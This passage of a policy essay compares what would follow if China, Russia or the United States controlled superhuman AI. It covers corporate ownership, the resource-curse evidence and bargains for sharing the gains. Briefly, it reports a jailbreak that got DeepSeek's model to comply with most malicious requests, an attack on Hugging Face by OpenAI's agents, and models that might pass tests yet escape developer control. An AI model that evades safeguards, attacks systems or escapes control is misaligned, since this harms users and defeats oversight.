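The appeals court's reasoning is less encouraging, because the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change how its systems behave, and Forethought worries about company leaders for the same reason. But if governments responded by buying only AI whose makers had built in no limits of their own, the only limits left would be the government's. In Forethought's scenario, robot soldiers obeyed an illegal order for this reason.

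The dispute also did not test what a government would do if one company had the only superhuman AI. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so it did not need to force Anthropic to train a model. Without other suppliers, a company's refusal would matter far more, and the government would have a much stronger motive to take the company over.

### Would a secure ruler relax?

Some people who want America to stay ahead still expect that most people would live fairly well under permanent Chinese rule. They argue in online forums on AI risk that governments police speech because they fear losing power, so a party that nobody could overthrow might tolerate critics and small protests, and use drones to stop only serious violence. Superhuman AI might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962, which caused a famine that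 killed tens of millions.

They know that China persecutes minorities, but think this would matter little in a future with trillions of people, most of whom would belong to the majority culture. That conclusion depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. It also allows that minorities might stop suffering because the state had forcibly assimilated them. Anyone who thinks persecution is wrong regardless of total welfare will reject this part of the argument.

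These writers still prefer an American lead, because they expect little moral progress under the party. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, often because people were free to argue for unpopular ideas. A party with the final say on doctrine might lock in today's moral views. If humanity settled other star systems, the difference between a tolerable future and an excellent one would affect an enormous number of lives. The writers blame the political system rather than Chinese culture, and cite Taiwan, which shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

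Others in these debates are indifferent or lean slightly towards Chinese control. One reason is that Western democracy may not survive superhuman AI anyway. It might break up into groups that each had vast computing power and made their own rules, and some of those groups could do terrible things. Another reason is that people who live far from both the United States and China have had more to fear from American bombs than from Chinese ones. The usual reply is that China may have been restrained because it was weaker, in which case a decisive lead would remove the restraint.

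Some defenders of China's system add that it has its own checks. According to an old Chinese idea, an oppressive ruler loses the right to rule, and the people may rise against him. Similarly, they say, popular anger can force the party to change course. But this check works only if the government has reason to fear a revolt, and automated enforcement would remove that reason.

There is little evidence on whether rulers loosen control once they feel secure. According to Chatham House, the party has moved from open violence towards selective, pre-emptive coercion, and increasingly relies on algorithms instead of force. Life may have become less violent for people who stay out of politics, but the party has not given up any power. Few dictatorships have loosened control just because they felt safe.

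AI would also make repression easier. A ruler with little to fear would have less need to censor people, but censoring them would take almost no effort. If he did allow more freedom, he could take it back whenever he liked.

### Party rule and one-man rule

If China controlled the AI, control might rest with the party leadership as a group or with one man. A leader who depends on his colleagues can lose their support. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Chinese party abandoned much of Mao's programme within a few years of his death. Xi Jinping has already weakened such checks on the leader, most visibly in 2018, when China abolished presidential term limits.

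If the AI obeyed only the party's leader, he would no longer need the party. Forethought notes that people could use AI to seize power in an autocracy as well as in a democracy. After a Chinese victory, party rule might therefore give way to one-man rule, and senior officials have a strong personal interest in preventing that.

Rule by a party would probably be less dangerous than rule by one man. A group of leaders can argue with one another, replace a failing colleague and recruit new members with different ideas. With a single ruler, the outcome would depend on his character, and nobody could correct his mistakes. He might be generous or even give up power, but nobody could force him to.

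Russia is closer to one-man rule than China. Constitutional changes in 2020 allow Vladimir Putin to stay in office until 2036. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, and it met little resistance before he called it off. Having seen how few of his own forces would fight for him, Putin has even more to gain from robot soldiers than the Chinese party does. Russia already uses facial recognition for political control, as Beraja and colleagues mention. The argument that China fights few foreign wars does not apply to Russia, which is at war in Ukraine. Russian control would therefore probably be worse than Chinese control, but it is much less likely.

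### Who would take more care over safety?

If losing control of AI would be worse than a dictatorship, it might be better for the more careful developer to win, whatever its politics. CNAS, a think tank, judges that China's "deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk that China and the United States can influence, and it recommends that the United States extend its lead.

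The available figures only partly support the claim that Chinese AI companies are less careful than American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The three Chinese companies it graded, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or D minus, but so did the American companies xAI and Meta. The gap between the highest and lowest American grades was as wide as the gap between the best American grade and the best Chinese one.

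American government testers also examined DeepSeek's models in 2025. When they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. The testers worked for a government that wants to beat China, and the models are now old. The test also measured how well a model resists misuse by its customers, not whether its makers can control it.

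Chinese companies must test their models before release, but largely for political reasons. Under a 2025 national standard, described by Ryan and colleagues, developers must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data and exclude any source with more than 5 per cent "illegal or undesirable information". They must also test each model on at least 2,000 questions that cover 31 kinds of risk. Much of this is meant to stop models from criticising the Communist Party, and a model could pass every test and still try to escape its developers' control.

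The Chinese government can keep a model off the market, while the United States has no federal law that requires approval before release. If Beijing became worried about losing control of AI, it could add tests for dangerous abilities to its existing approval process. It could also end the competition among its companies by merging their projects, although a single project would make one-man rule easier.

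The leading American companies appear to do more safety research than the Chinese ones, but they have had serious failures, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A Chinese lead would probably be narrow, which would leave less time for safety work than a large American lead would.

### How the comparison changes with the assumptions

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on these judgements. Suppose that losing control of the AI counts as a harm of 100 and a lasting dictatorship as 30. Assume also that each country's project has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the winning project keeps control, a Chinese victory always leads to a lasting dictatorship, and an American victory does so 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected harm on these assumptions and then with some of them changed.

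| Assumptions | Chinese victory | American victory |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 37 | 13 |
| American checks on power fail half the time | 37 | 24 |
| Secure rulers relax, so a lasting dictatorship counts as 10 | 19 | 11 |
| The American project has a 30% chance of losing control | 37 | 32 |
| Secure rulers relax and the American project has a 30% chance of losing control | 19 | 31 |

A Chinese victory is worse in every row except the last, but the difference ranges from 5 to 24 points. If racing raised the risk of America losing control of its AI from 10 to 30 per cent, that increase would cancel about four fifths of the benefit of an American victory, even if racing made that victory certain.

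## Who would own the gains inside the controlling state?

A country could win the race to superhuman AI without making most of its people any richer. That would depend on who inside the country held which rights over the system. Lawyers often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights, and four of them matter here:

- the right to use the AI, for example to design drugs or run a police force;
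- the right to take the income it earns;
- the right to exclude others, by keeping the model secret or turning customers away;
- the right to direct it, by deciding what its makers train it to do and to refuse.

Different people can hold these rights over the same system. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in an AI company gets some of the income but cannot tell the AI what to do. A police force may use the AI without owning any of the company. The right to direct is probably worth the most, because courts and officials have to enforce the other three. If the AI ran the courts and somebody else directed it, a shareholder could do little about an unpaid dividend.

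The table shows roughly who holds each right under four arrangements. The second is hypothetical, since nobody has yet nationalised a frontier project.

| | Use | Income | Exclusion | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese private company (DeepSeek)** | Anyone who downloads its open models | Founder and investors | Founder, unless the state steps in | Founder, within the party's rules |
| **Nationalised project** | Ministries and whoever they admit | The treasury | The government | The country's leaders |
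| **Russian state-controlled company (Sber)** | The bank, its customers and the state | The state and other shareholders, about half each | Managers and the government | Managers the Kremlin accepts |
| **Listed American company (Anthropic)** | Paying customers | Shareholders | The company, within export law | A board that a trust and the founders elect |

### How the Chinese state reaches into private companies

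On paper, DeepSeek belongs mostly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. When it raised about 51 billion yuan in its first funding round in June 2026, Liang put in about 20 billion himself, which kept him in charge, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion. In that round, 31 outside investors invested through a partnership that owns about 17 per cent of DeepSeek, and they get no votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑海云 [Zheng Haiyun], 2026).

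State-owned investors supplied about 27 per cent of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 per cent of the first, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (2026). They include China Mobile and China Telecom, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported. But 27 per cent of a 17 per cent stake is less than 5 per cent of the company. The state's national AI fund put about 1 billion yuan into the first round outside the voteless partnership, so it may have a small vote.

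Shareholdings therefore give the Chinese state a small part of DeepSeek's income and very little formal say in what the company's AI does. The state has four other ways to influence a private company.

The most widespread is the party committee. The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in every company with three or more party members. Company law obliges the company to provide the "necessary conditions" for it but does not define its role, as the US-China Business Council's *Fact Sheet* explains. The party's power is explicit in state-owned companies, which are expected, under a policy that began in 2015, to write its leadership into their charters. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) found that the model wording in effect ranks the party above the board of directors. *Corporate Governance in China* concludes that party organisations dominate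 big decisions in state companies, while shareholders usually dominate them in private companies.

A party committee without formal powers can still matter if its members run the company, because they don't need an order from the committee to know what the party wants. CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance* cites a 2018 article on a party website that praised the overlap between Tencent's party organisation and its management.

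The second way is a special management share, usually called a golden share, which is a small stake, often 1 per cent, with unusual powers. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), from Sayari, a company that sells research on corporate records, describes the best-documented case. In April 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and Wu Shugang, who had worked for the internet regulator, joined its board. Wu has a say over strategy, mergers and the division of profits, and a vote on the pay and appointment of the top three executives.

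However, golden shares do not all give the state the same powers. The video company Kuaishou said its state investor had no veto. Most known cases involve companies that publish news, videos or social media posts, although Sayari thinks the state could use the same method in other industries.

State investment funds are the third way. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how government money has reshaped the funding of technology companies. One fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, has invested in more than 40 companies, including the AI company SenseTime. Most of these investments do not seem to be golden shares, according to Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*. The investments give the state a share of the profits and give companies that want more money later a reason to keep officials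 happy.

The fourth is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which affects who can use a company's technology. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request their help. Another article requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights, and some legal scholars think foreign governments have exaggerated how far the law reaches. But a company that objected to a demand could not appeal to a court independent of the party. An agency could probably use the law to get access to DeepSeek's best unreleased model while Liang still owned the company and collected the profits.

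The government can also destroy a company's income by decree. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and the largest tutoring companies lost most of their remaining market value within days. If DeepSeek built a superhuman AI, the party could put its own people in charge of the model and leave Liang's shares alone. He would then have the profits without the power, like the founders of the imaginary company Meridian.

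### How the Russian state controls Sber and Yandex

The Russian government owns half of Sber plus one share. The bank usually pays out half its profit as dividends. These came to about 787 billion roubles for 2024, so the state received a little under 400 billion and other shareholders got the rest. Many of them are ordinary Russians with small holdings, who can vote but can never outvote the government.

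The Russian state can also influence who owns a company without buying shares, as it did with Yandex. Yandex's parent company was Dutch and listed in New York. From 2009 Sber held a special share that could block the sale of a large stake. In 2019 this share passed to a foundation with a similar veto. After the invasion of Ukraine, Yandex sold its news service to VK, a state-controlled internet company. In July 2024 the Dutch parent completed the sale of its Russian business to a group of managers and Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, or about $5 billion. Russian rules barred owners from "unfriendly" countries from selling for more than half the market value. The state was not openly among the buyers, but it had decided who could own the company and roughly what they would pay.

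Other owners have lost their companies. In 2023 the government took temporary control of the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg, and put a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, in charge of Danone's. Prosecutors have also gone to court to take companies from Russian owners, including the car dealer Rolf and Moscow's Domodedovo airport. NSP, a Moscow law firm, estimated in 2025 that the state had seized assets worth about $50 billion in three years.

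These seizures make private ownership in Russia depend on political favour. If Sber or Yandex somehow built a superhuman AI, the income from it would probably go to the state and to people close to the president, who could take it from anyone who became disloyal. Robot soldiers would make the president less dependent on rich allies, so he might have less reason to share the income with them.

### Who owns Anthropic?

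Anthropic's share structure separates income from direction even more openly than DeepSeek's. Its October 2026 filing to go public set out five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. Four of them show how it works:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry a claim on profits and one vote each. Together they can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote.
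- Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no vote in most matters. Amazon and Google hold them.
- A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits.
- A single Class T share, also without a claim on profits, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company after it went public and Google owned 13.4 per cent. Together they have more than a quarter of the claim on profits but almost no votes. Ordinary shareholders can vote, but their votes rarely matter. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

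The founders' power could last for decades. Each has promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but that would not affect the Class F share, which disappears only if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a weaker check on them than its board majority suggests.

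Very little of the income would go to the general public. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, about 6 or 7 per cent of the company, at $83 each in its public offering (Anthropic, 2026). It set aside up to a fifth of the offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so they could buy little more than 1 per cent of the company. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, these were worth about $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each American if the fund divided all of it among them.

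Suppliers also get paid before shareholders do. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Several suppliers are also shareholders. If competition drove down the price of AI, much of the income might go to whoever owned the chips and power stations rather than to the company that trained the model.

The founders of both Anthropic and DeepSeek can therefore direct an AI system while other people receive much of its income. The two arrangements differ mainly in what protects them from the government. A US president could use the Defense Production Act to put government orders ahead of other customers', but the company could go to court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. The US Constitution also requires compensation if the government takes private property. These protections apply to the company's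 owners, however, and give nothing to Americans who own no shares.

### How income normally reaches citizens

Most people in rich countries earn money by working. They may also receive government benefits, funded by taxes, or income from shares, usually held through a pension fund. Votes and strikes help them protect these sources of income, all of which superhuman AI could weaken.

Wages depend on what it would cost to get the same work done another way. If an AI can do an accountant's job for 50 cents an hour, employers have no commercial reason to pay an accountant $40. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) compares the possibilities using a standard model of production, in which one input can replace another more or less easily. If AI strongly substitutes for people, wages fall, and the value of an extra human worker may approach zero. Wages can rise along with output if AI makes human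 work more useful.

Superhuman AI seems more likely to replace people, since by definition it does nearly all intellectual work far better. People would keep some jobs because customers want a human, as with priests and nurses, or because the law requires one. In a 2025 paper, the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which labour's share of income falls towards zero, but output grows so much that average wages need not be lower than before. Workers could therefore be better off than now and still receive only a tiny part of what the economy produces.

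People could also become poorer while their country became richer. Suppose AI doubles a country's output from 100 to 200, and labour's share of income falls from 55 per cent to 20 per cent. Labour income would then fall from 55 to 40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour income | 55 | 40 |
| Other income | 45 | 160 |

Workers' income falls from 55 to 40, a loss of 27 per cent, although the country's output doubles from 100 to 200. The people who own the AI, chips, land and companies receive more than three and a half times as much as before. Compensating the workers would be cheap, because a tax of about 9 per cent on the owners' income would raise the missing 15. Giving workers 55 per cent of the larger economy, the same share as before, would require a tax of about 44 per cent, which would raise 70.

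The same example shows how far the government's financial interest in its workers could shrink. If it taxes wages at 30 per cent and other income at 15 per cent, its revenue rises from about 23 to 36, but the share from wages falls from 71 per cent to 33 per cent.

Shares would make up for lost wages only for people who owned enough of them. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares held by all American households. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that index funds could soon give many Americans with workplace pensions a small stake in Anthropic. That would help someone about to retire with a large pension much more than a 20-year-old who had no savings and whose work no longer had any value. Anthropic also does not plan to pay dividends, so its shareholders will make money only if the share price rises.

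The political channels would weaken too. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call this "human redundancy". They argue that people have had a stake in the political order because rulers and employers needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with officials. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that democracies taxed the rich most heavily after mass conscription in the two world wars. Voters then thought the rich should pay because the poor had fought, an argument that a government with a robot army would never face.

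Voting is the one channel of influence that does not depend on being economically useful, because a person's vote counts for as much after losing a job as before. If elections still decided who directed the AI, citizens of a democracy might therefore still be able to claim the gains by voting, which citizens of a party-state never could.

### Do rulers neglect people they don't need?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, that governments and companies would stop investing in people once AI did their work. The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to end up worse governed. As Amadori and colleagues summarise the comparison, rulers who can live off oil depend less on an educated and productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools, roads or freedom. Drago and Laine think AI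 could have the same effect on advanced economies. They want developers to build AI that makes people more useful rather than replacing them, and to spread control of it widely.

The evidence on oil and dictatorship is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined records going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Dependence on oil might instead be a result of dictatorship, if bad government had ruined a country's other industries.

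Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's own data, and found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980, but not earlier. They thought this was because governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and began to keep most of the profits, which had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, a government that received all the income from a nationalised AI project would resemble an oil state more closely than one that had to tax private AI companies.

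All three papers are about democracy, which is only indirectly related to whether rulers look after people. In a 2013 paper, Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels tested this more directly in Brazil, where some towns receive large royalties from offshore oil that otherwise has little effect on their economies. These towns reported spending much more on housing, schools and health, but residents' living conditions barely improved. Luis Martínez later found, similarly, that local governments in Colombia improved public services more with extra tax revenue than with extra oil money. These studies are good evidence that officials take less care with money that does not come from local taxpayers. But these local governments still needed their residents to work, so the studies cannot show what rulers do when they don't need people's work.

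*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxes on AI, applies the resource curse to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have free schools and health care and many have well-paid government jobs. The Gulf monarchies are the best evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which rulers neglect citizens whose taxes and labour they don't need. In Qatar, migrants make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. Citizens pay no income tax and the economy could manage without most of their labour, yet the state gives them generous benefits and gives far less to the migrants, whose work it does need.

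Rulers can be generous to people whose work they don't need. Kinship and loyalty may partly explain this in Qatar, which has only a few hundred thousand citizens. Fear of revolt is probably another reason. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and benefits. A ruler whose AI could prevent any revolt would not have that reason to spend, and China's 1.4 billion people are too many for personal ties to motivate the same generosity.

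Norway is the usual counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and saved much of the money in a public fund, now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Governments are meant to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year, and they have mostly kept to this. But Norway was already a stable democracy with strong unions and an honest civil service when it found the oil. Most Norwegians also work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so the government still needs them. Norway's experience therefore shows that good institutions can handle a sudden fortune, but not that they would survive if the public lost its economic importance.

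The evidence supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. A government that does not depend on its people may still look after them if voters can remove it, if it fears revolt, or if it feels some loyalty to them. AI would weaken the fear of revolt most. In a dictatorship, where voters can't remove the ruler, that would leave only his loyalty to his people, which he could lose at any time.

### Would a party-state share more?

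Some people expect the Chinese Communist Party to share the gains more evenly than an American government would. The party claims to be socialist, it does not need campaign money from billionaires, and it can overrule any company that objects to higher taxes. In the United States, wealthy owners could use part of their new income to lobby against sharing the rest. China's leader can also probably get more money from companies by asking for it than an American president could. After Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity" in 2021, Tencent and Alibaba each promised to spend 100 billion yuan on social causes.

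Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the Chinese state held close to 60 per cent of the shares in Chinese companies in 2015. If a government owned 60 per cent of whatever earned the 160 in the worked example, it would receive 96 without taxing anybody, more than six times what it needed to compensate the workers.

China has shown that it can help poor people on a large scale. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty over four decades. From 2013 to 2020 the government spent about 1.6 trillion yuan on a campaign to reach the last poor villages, and sent officials to live in them. Almost everyone now has basic health insurance. But most people escaped poverty by finding better-paid work, and superhuman AI would remove that option.

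The record on taxes and transfers is much weaker. Household spending was about 40 per cent of China's economic output in 2024, compared with about 68 per cent in the United States. This is partly because Chinese families save more, and partly because companies and the state receive so much of the income. Income tax, which usually takes more from the rich, raises about 1 per cent of output in China and about 8 per cent in the average rich democracy. China relies more on taxes on goods, which poor people pay too. It has no inheritance tax, and a plan to extend property tax beyond trials in two cities stalled after 2021.

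Public ownership has not brought citizens much money either. In 2024 the budget that collects profits from state-owned companies took in about 0.5 per cent of national output. The companies kept most of their remaining profits and invested them. By 2020 the government had transferred shares worth 1.68 trillion yuan to social security funds, which is the nearest thing China has to a citizens' stake in state companies. But pensioners cannot sell those shares or vote with them, and the party could take them back.

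Old people are a useful test of how a state treats those whose work it does not need. In 2023 the basic pension for Chinese farmers and others outside formal jobs averaged a little over 200 yuan a month, about $30. Retired urban employees got about 3,700 yuan. The average retired American worker gets about $2,000 a month in Social Security, more than 60 times as much as the Chinese farmer, although output per person is only about six times higher in the United States. Some of this difference arises because the farmers paid in very little. But retired Americans also vote in large numbers and punish politicians who threaten their benefits, which retired Chinese farmers cannot do.

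Xi has also objected to generous benefits, warning in a 2021 Qiushi article against "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". That argument would be much weaker if the economy no longer needed people to work, and a rich enough state would not have to worry about the cost. So China may be more generous with superhuman AI than its record suggests. In 2025 it began its first national cash payment for young children, 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. This shows that the party's view of benefits can change, but the birth rate was falling and the government wanted more future workers. A state that no longer needed workers would lose that motive.

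The United States redistributes less through taxes and benefits than most rich democracies, and its government might also fail to tax AI companies properly. But poorer Americans would have a strong reason to vote for higher taxes on the 160, and they would greatly outnumber the people who received most of it. China's government is better placed to share the gains quickly if its leaders want to, but American voters can more easily insist on it, as long as they can still remove their leaders.

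*Position* urges governments to act while they still need their citizens, by taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. A tax or a public fund would still need people to defend it. Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature refused to pay that much. Chinese citizens could not have challenged such a cut in an independent court or voted out the leader who made it.

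## What claim would other countries have on the gains?

Most people would live outside whichever state controlled the AI. About 96 per cent of humanity lives outside the United States and about 83 per cent outside China. Foreigners cannot vote for a share of the gains, and international law gives them no right to the profits from another country's technology. They would have to get any share through trade, investment, treaties or generosity.

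### How gains cross borders today

New technology already benefits foreigners in at least six ways, and a determined government could cut off most of them.

| How foreigners gain | Could the controlling state stop it? |
|---|---|
| Cheaper and better goods | Yes, by banning exports, though its own companies would lose sales |
| Shares in foreign companies | Yes, by freezing or seizing the shares |
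| Taxes on multinationals | Often, by threatening any government that imposes them |
| Expired patents | Not for published inventions, but it could keep new ones secret |
| Open-weight models | Not for models people have already downloaded, but it could ban new releases |
| Aid | Yes, at any time |

The gains from new technology have probably spread mostly through cheaper goods. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest, because competitors copied the inventions and prices fell. A company with the only superhuman AI would have no close competitors and could charge much more.

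Shares give foreigners a more direct claim. Foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares, and Norway's public fund alone owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. But a shareholder's rights depend on governments that may stop respecting them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia forced departing foreign owners to sell their companies cheaply. Foreigners who buy shares in Alibaba get part of a Cayman Islands company, which has only a contractual claim to some of the Chinese business.

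A government can tax what a foreign company earns from its residents, but a more powerful government can make it drop the tax. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 per cent tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A state with the only superhuman AI could also threaten to withhold access to it.

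Patents normally last 20 years, and in return the inventor must publish how the invention works. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the leader might file patents on an unprecedented scale. If AI made progress ten times faster, a patent would last through 200 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the invention might be worthless by the time the patent expired. Other governments can override a patent within their own borders, as India did in 2012 when it let a local company make a cancer drug for about 3 per cent of the original price. But they cannot do this with an invention that its owner keeps secret.

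Aid is the easiest form of sharing to stop. Rich countries gave about $212 billion in 2024, and the United States closed its main aid agency the following year. China's offer on AI is small so far. Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is seven or eight places a year per country if they are spread evenly over about 130 countries.

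### No world tax office

No international body can tax the income from AI and share it out. The United Nations relies on dues from its members, and the United States and China together owe 42 per cent of its regular budget. A country that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but nobody can make it pay. The European Union moves money between countries, but only among its members, and its budget is about 1 per cent of their income.

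Many international agencies depend on voluntary contributions. Lawfare points out that the World Health Organization gets over 75 per cent of its budget this way, and that donors can withdraw the money at any time. Some proposals for an international AI body call for a budget of more than $100 billion.

Governments have tried to share out the right to tax multinationals. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan that would have let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers lived. That part of the plan needed a treaty, which never came into force because the United States did not ratify it. Countries then began negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, but the American delegation walked out in February 2025.

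The closest thing to a world tax is an obscure rule in the Law of the Sea treaty. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must start paying a royalty after five years, and the money is distributed to other countries. The royalty eventually rises to 7 per cent of the value of production. By 2025 no country had paid it, and the United States has never joined the treaty.

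### Countries with no frontier AI

*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) looks at countries such as France, India and Britain, which have capable governments and large economies but cannot build frontier models alone. Together, the United States and China have 70 per cent of the world's top machine-learning researchers and 90 per cent of its computing power. Other countries mostly buy AI services that Washington or Beijing could cut off.

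A country can store oil or grain in case a supplier cuts it off, but it cannot stockpile AI, because every answer from a frontier model requires a working data centre. Countries can build data centres at home and run foreign models in them, but the models soon fall behind without updates, and the chips need replacing. Winter-Levy and Leicht think the great powers would use this dependence. They note that China has restricted exports of rare earths to put pressure on other countries, and that Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over a dispute about food standards.

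A country without frontier AI can still be harmed by it. Cheaper foreign AI could replace its workers, and criminals could use AI to attack its hospitals, while most of the profits and tax revenue went to other countries.

Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three ways for countries to keep access to frontier AI. Britain is allying itself closely with the United States, which works as long as Washington is friendly. Malaysia is courting both great powers, which works unless one of them forces it to choose between them. France says it wants to build its own models, but it lacks the energy, chips and researchers, and could spend a fortune on models that nobody prefers.

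They advise these countries to control something that the great powers need continually. The Dutch company ASML is their best example, because every maker of advanced chips depends on its machines and expertise. India's large stores of professional data might also give it leverage, but only until it sold them. Other countries could supply robots, precision engineering or pharmaceutical research.

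This is good advice while AI still depends on foreign suppliers. But superhuman AI might design a replacement for ASML's machines. The Netherlands would have the most leverage before the leader built that replacement, so it would have to use that leverage to get something lasting.

Leicht was more hopeful three days later in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The two essays are compatible if middle powers keep their access to frontier AI, since a country can benefit enormously from AI it did not invent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which help a country influence, develop and use AI in its own interests.

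Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Bangladesh earns more than four fifths of its export income from clothing, mainly because its wages are low. If robots in rich countries could sew shirts for less, Bangladesh would lose the income it uses to buy imports, including AI. Migrants from low- and middle-income countries also sent home about $685 billion in 2024, more than three times as much as all aid, and they too could lose their jobs to AI.

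### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rivals agree to share the gains while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it won, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both countries to prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them.

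A country should prefer a certain 20 per cent of the gains to a 20 per cent chance of all of them if each extra slice is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that all of the gains are worth 1 and a quarter of them is worth a half. A certain 20 per cent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.447, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Because √0.04 is 0.2, a country with that chance should accept any certain share above 4 per cent instead.

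The country more likely to win can also gain from a deal. The table uses an illustrative 80 per cent chance that the United States wins everything and a 20 per cent chance that China does.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Value of gambling on victory | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Smallest certain share worth accepting | 64% | 4% |
| Value of a certain share equal to its chance of winning | 0.894 | 0.447 |

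Together, the two countries in the race need at least 68 per cent of the gains, which leaves 32 per cent to bargain over. They could give 10 per cent to the rest of the world, keep 72 and 18 per cent for themselves, and both still do better than by gambling on winning. But they would not need to include anyone else, because a country with no chance of winning can't offer to give up that chance in return for a share. It would need some other leverage, such as control of ASML.

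A party indifferent to risk has no reason to swap a 20 per cent chance of all the gains for a guaranteed 20 per cent share, because it values the two equally. It would want a larger share before it signed, and a cautious rival might agree. A ruler who valued domination for its own sake would be harder to satisfy. If he valued a share at the square of its size, he would need a guaranteed share of about 45 per cent to give up a 20 per cent chance of everything.

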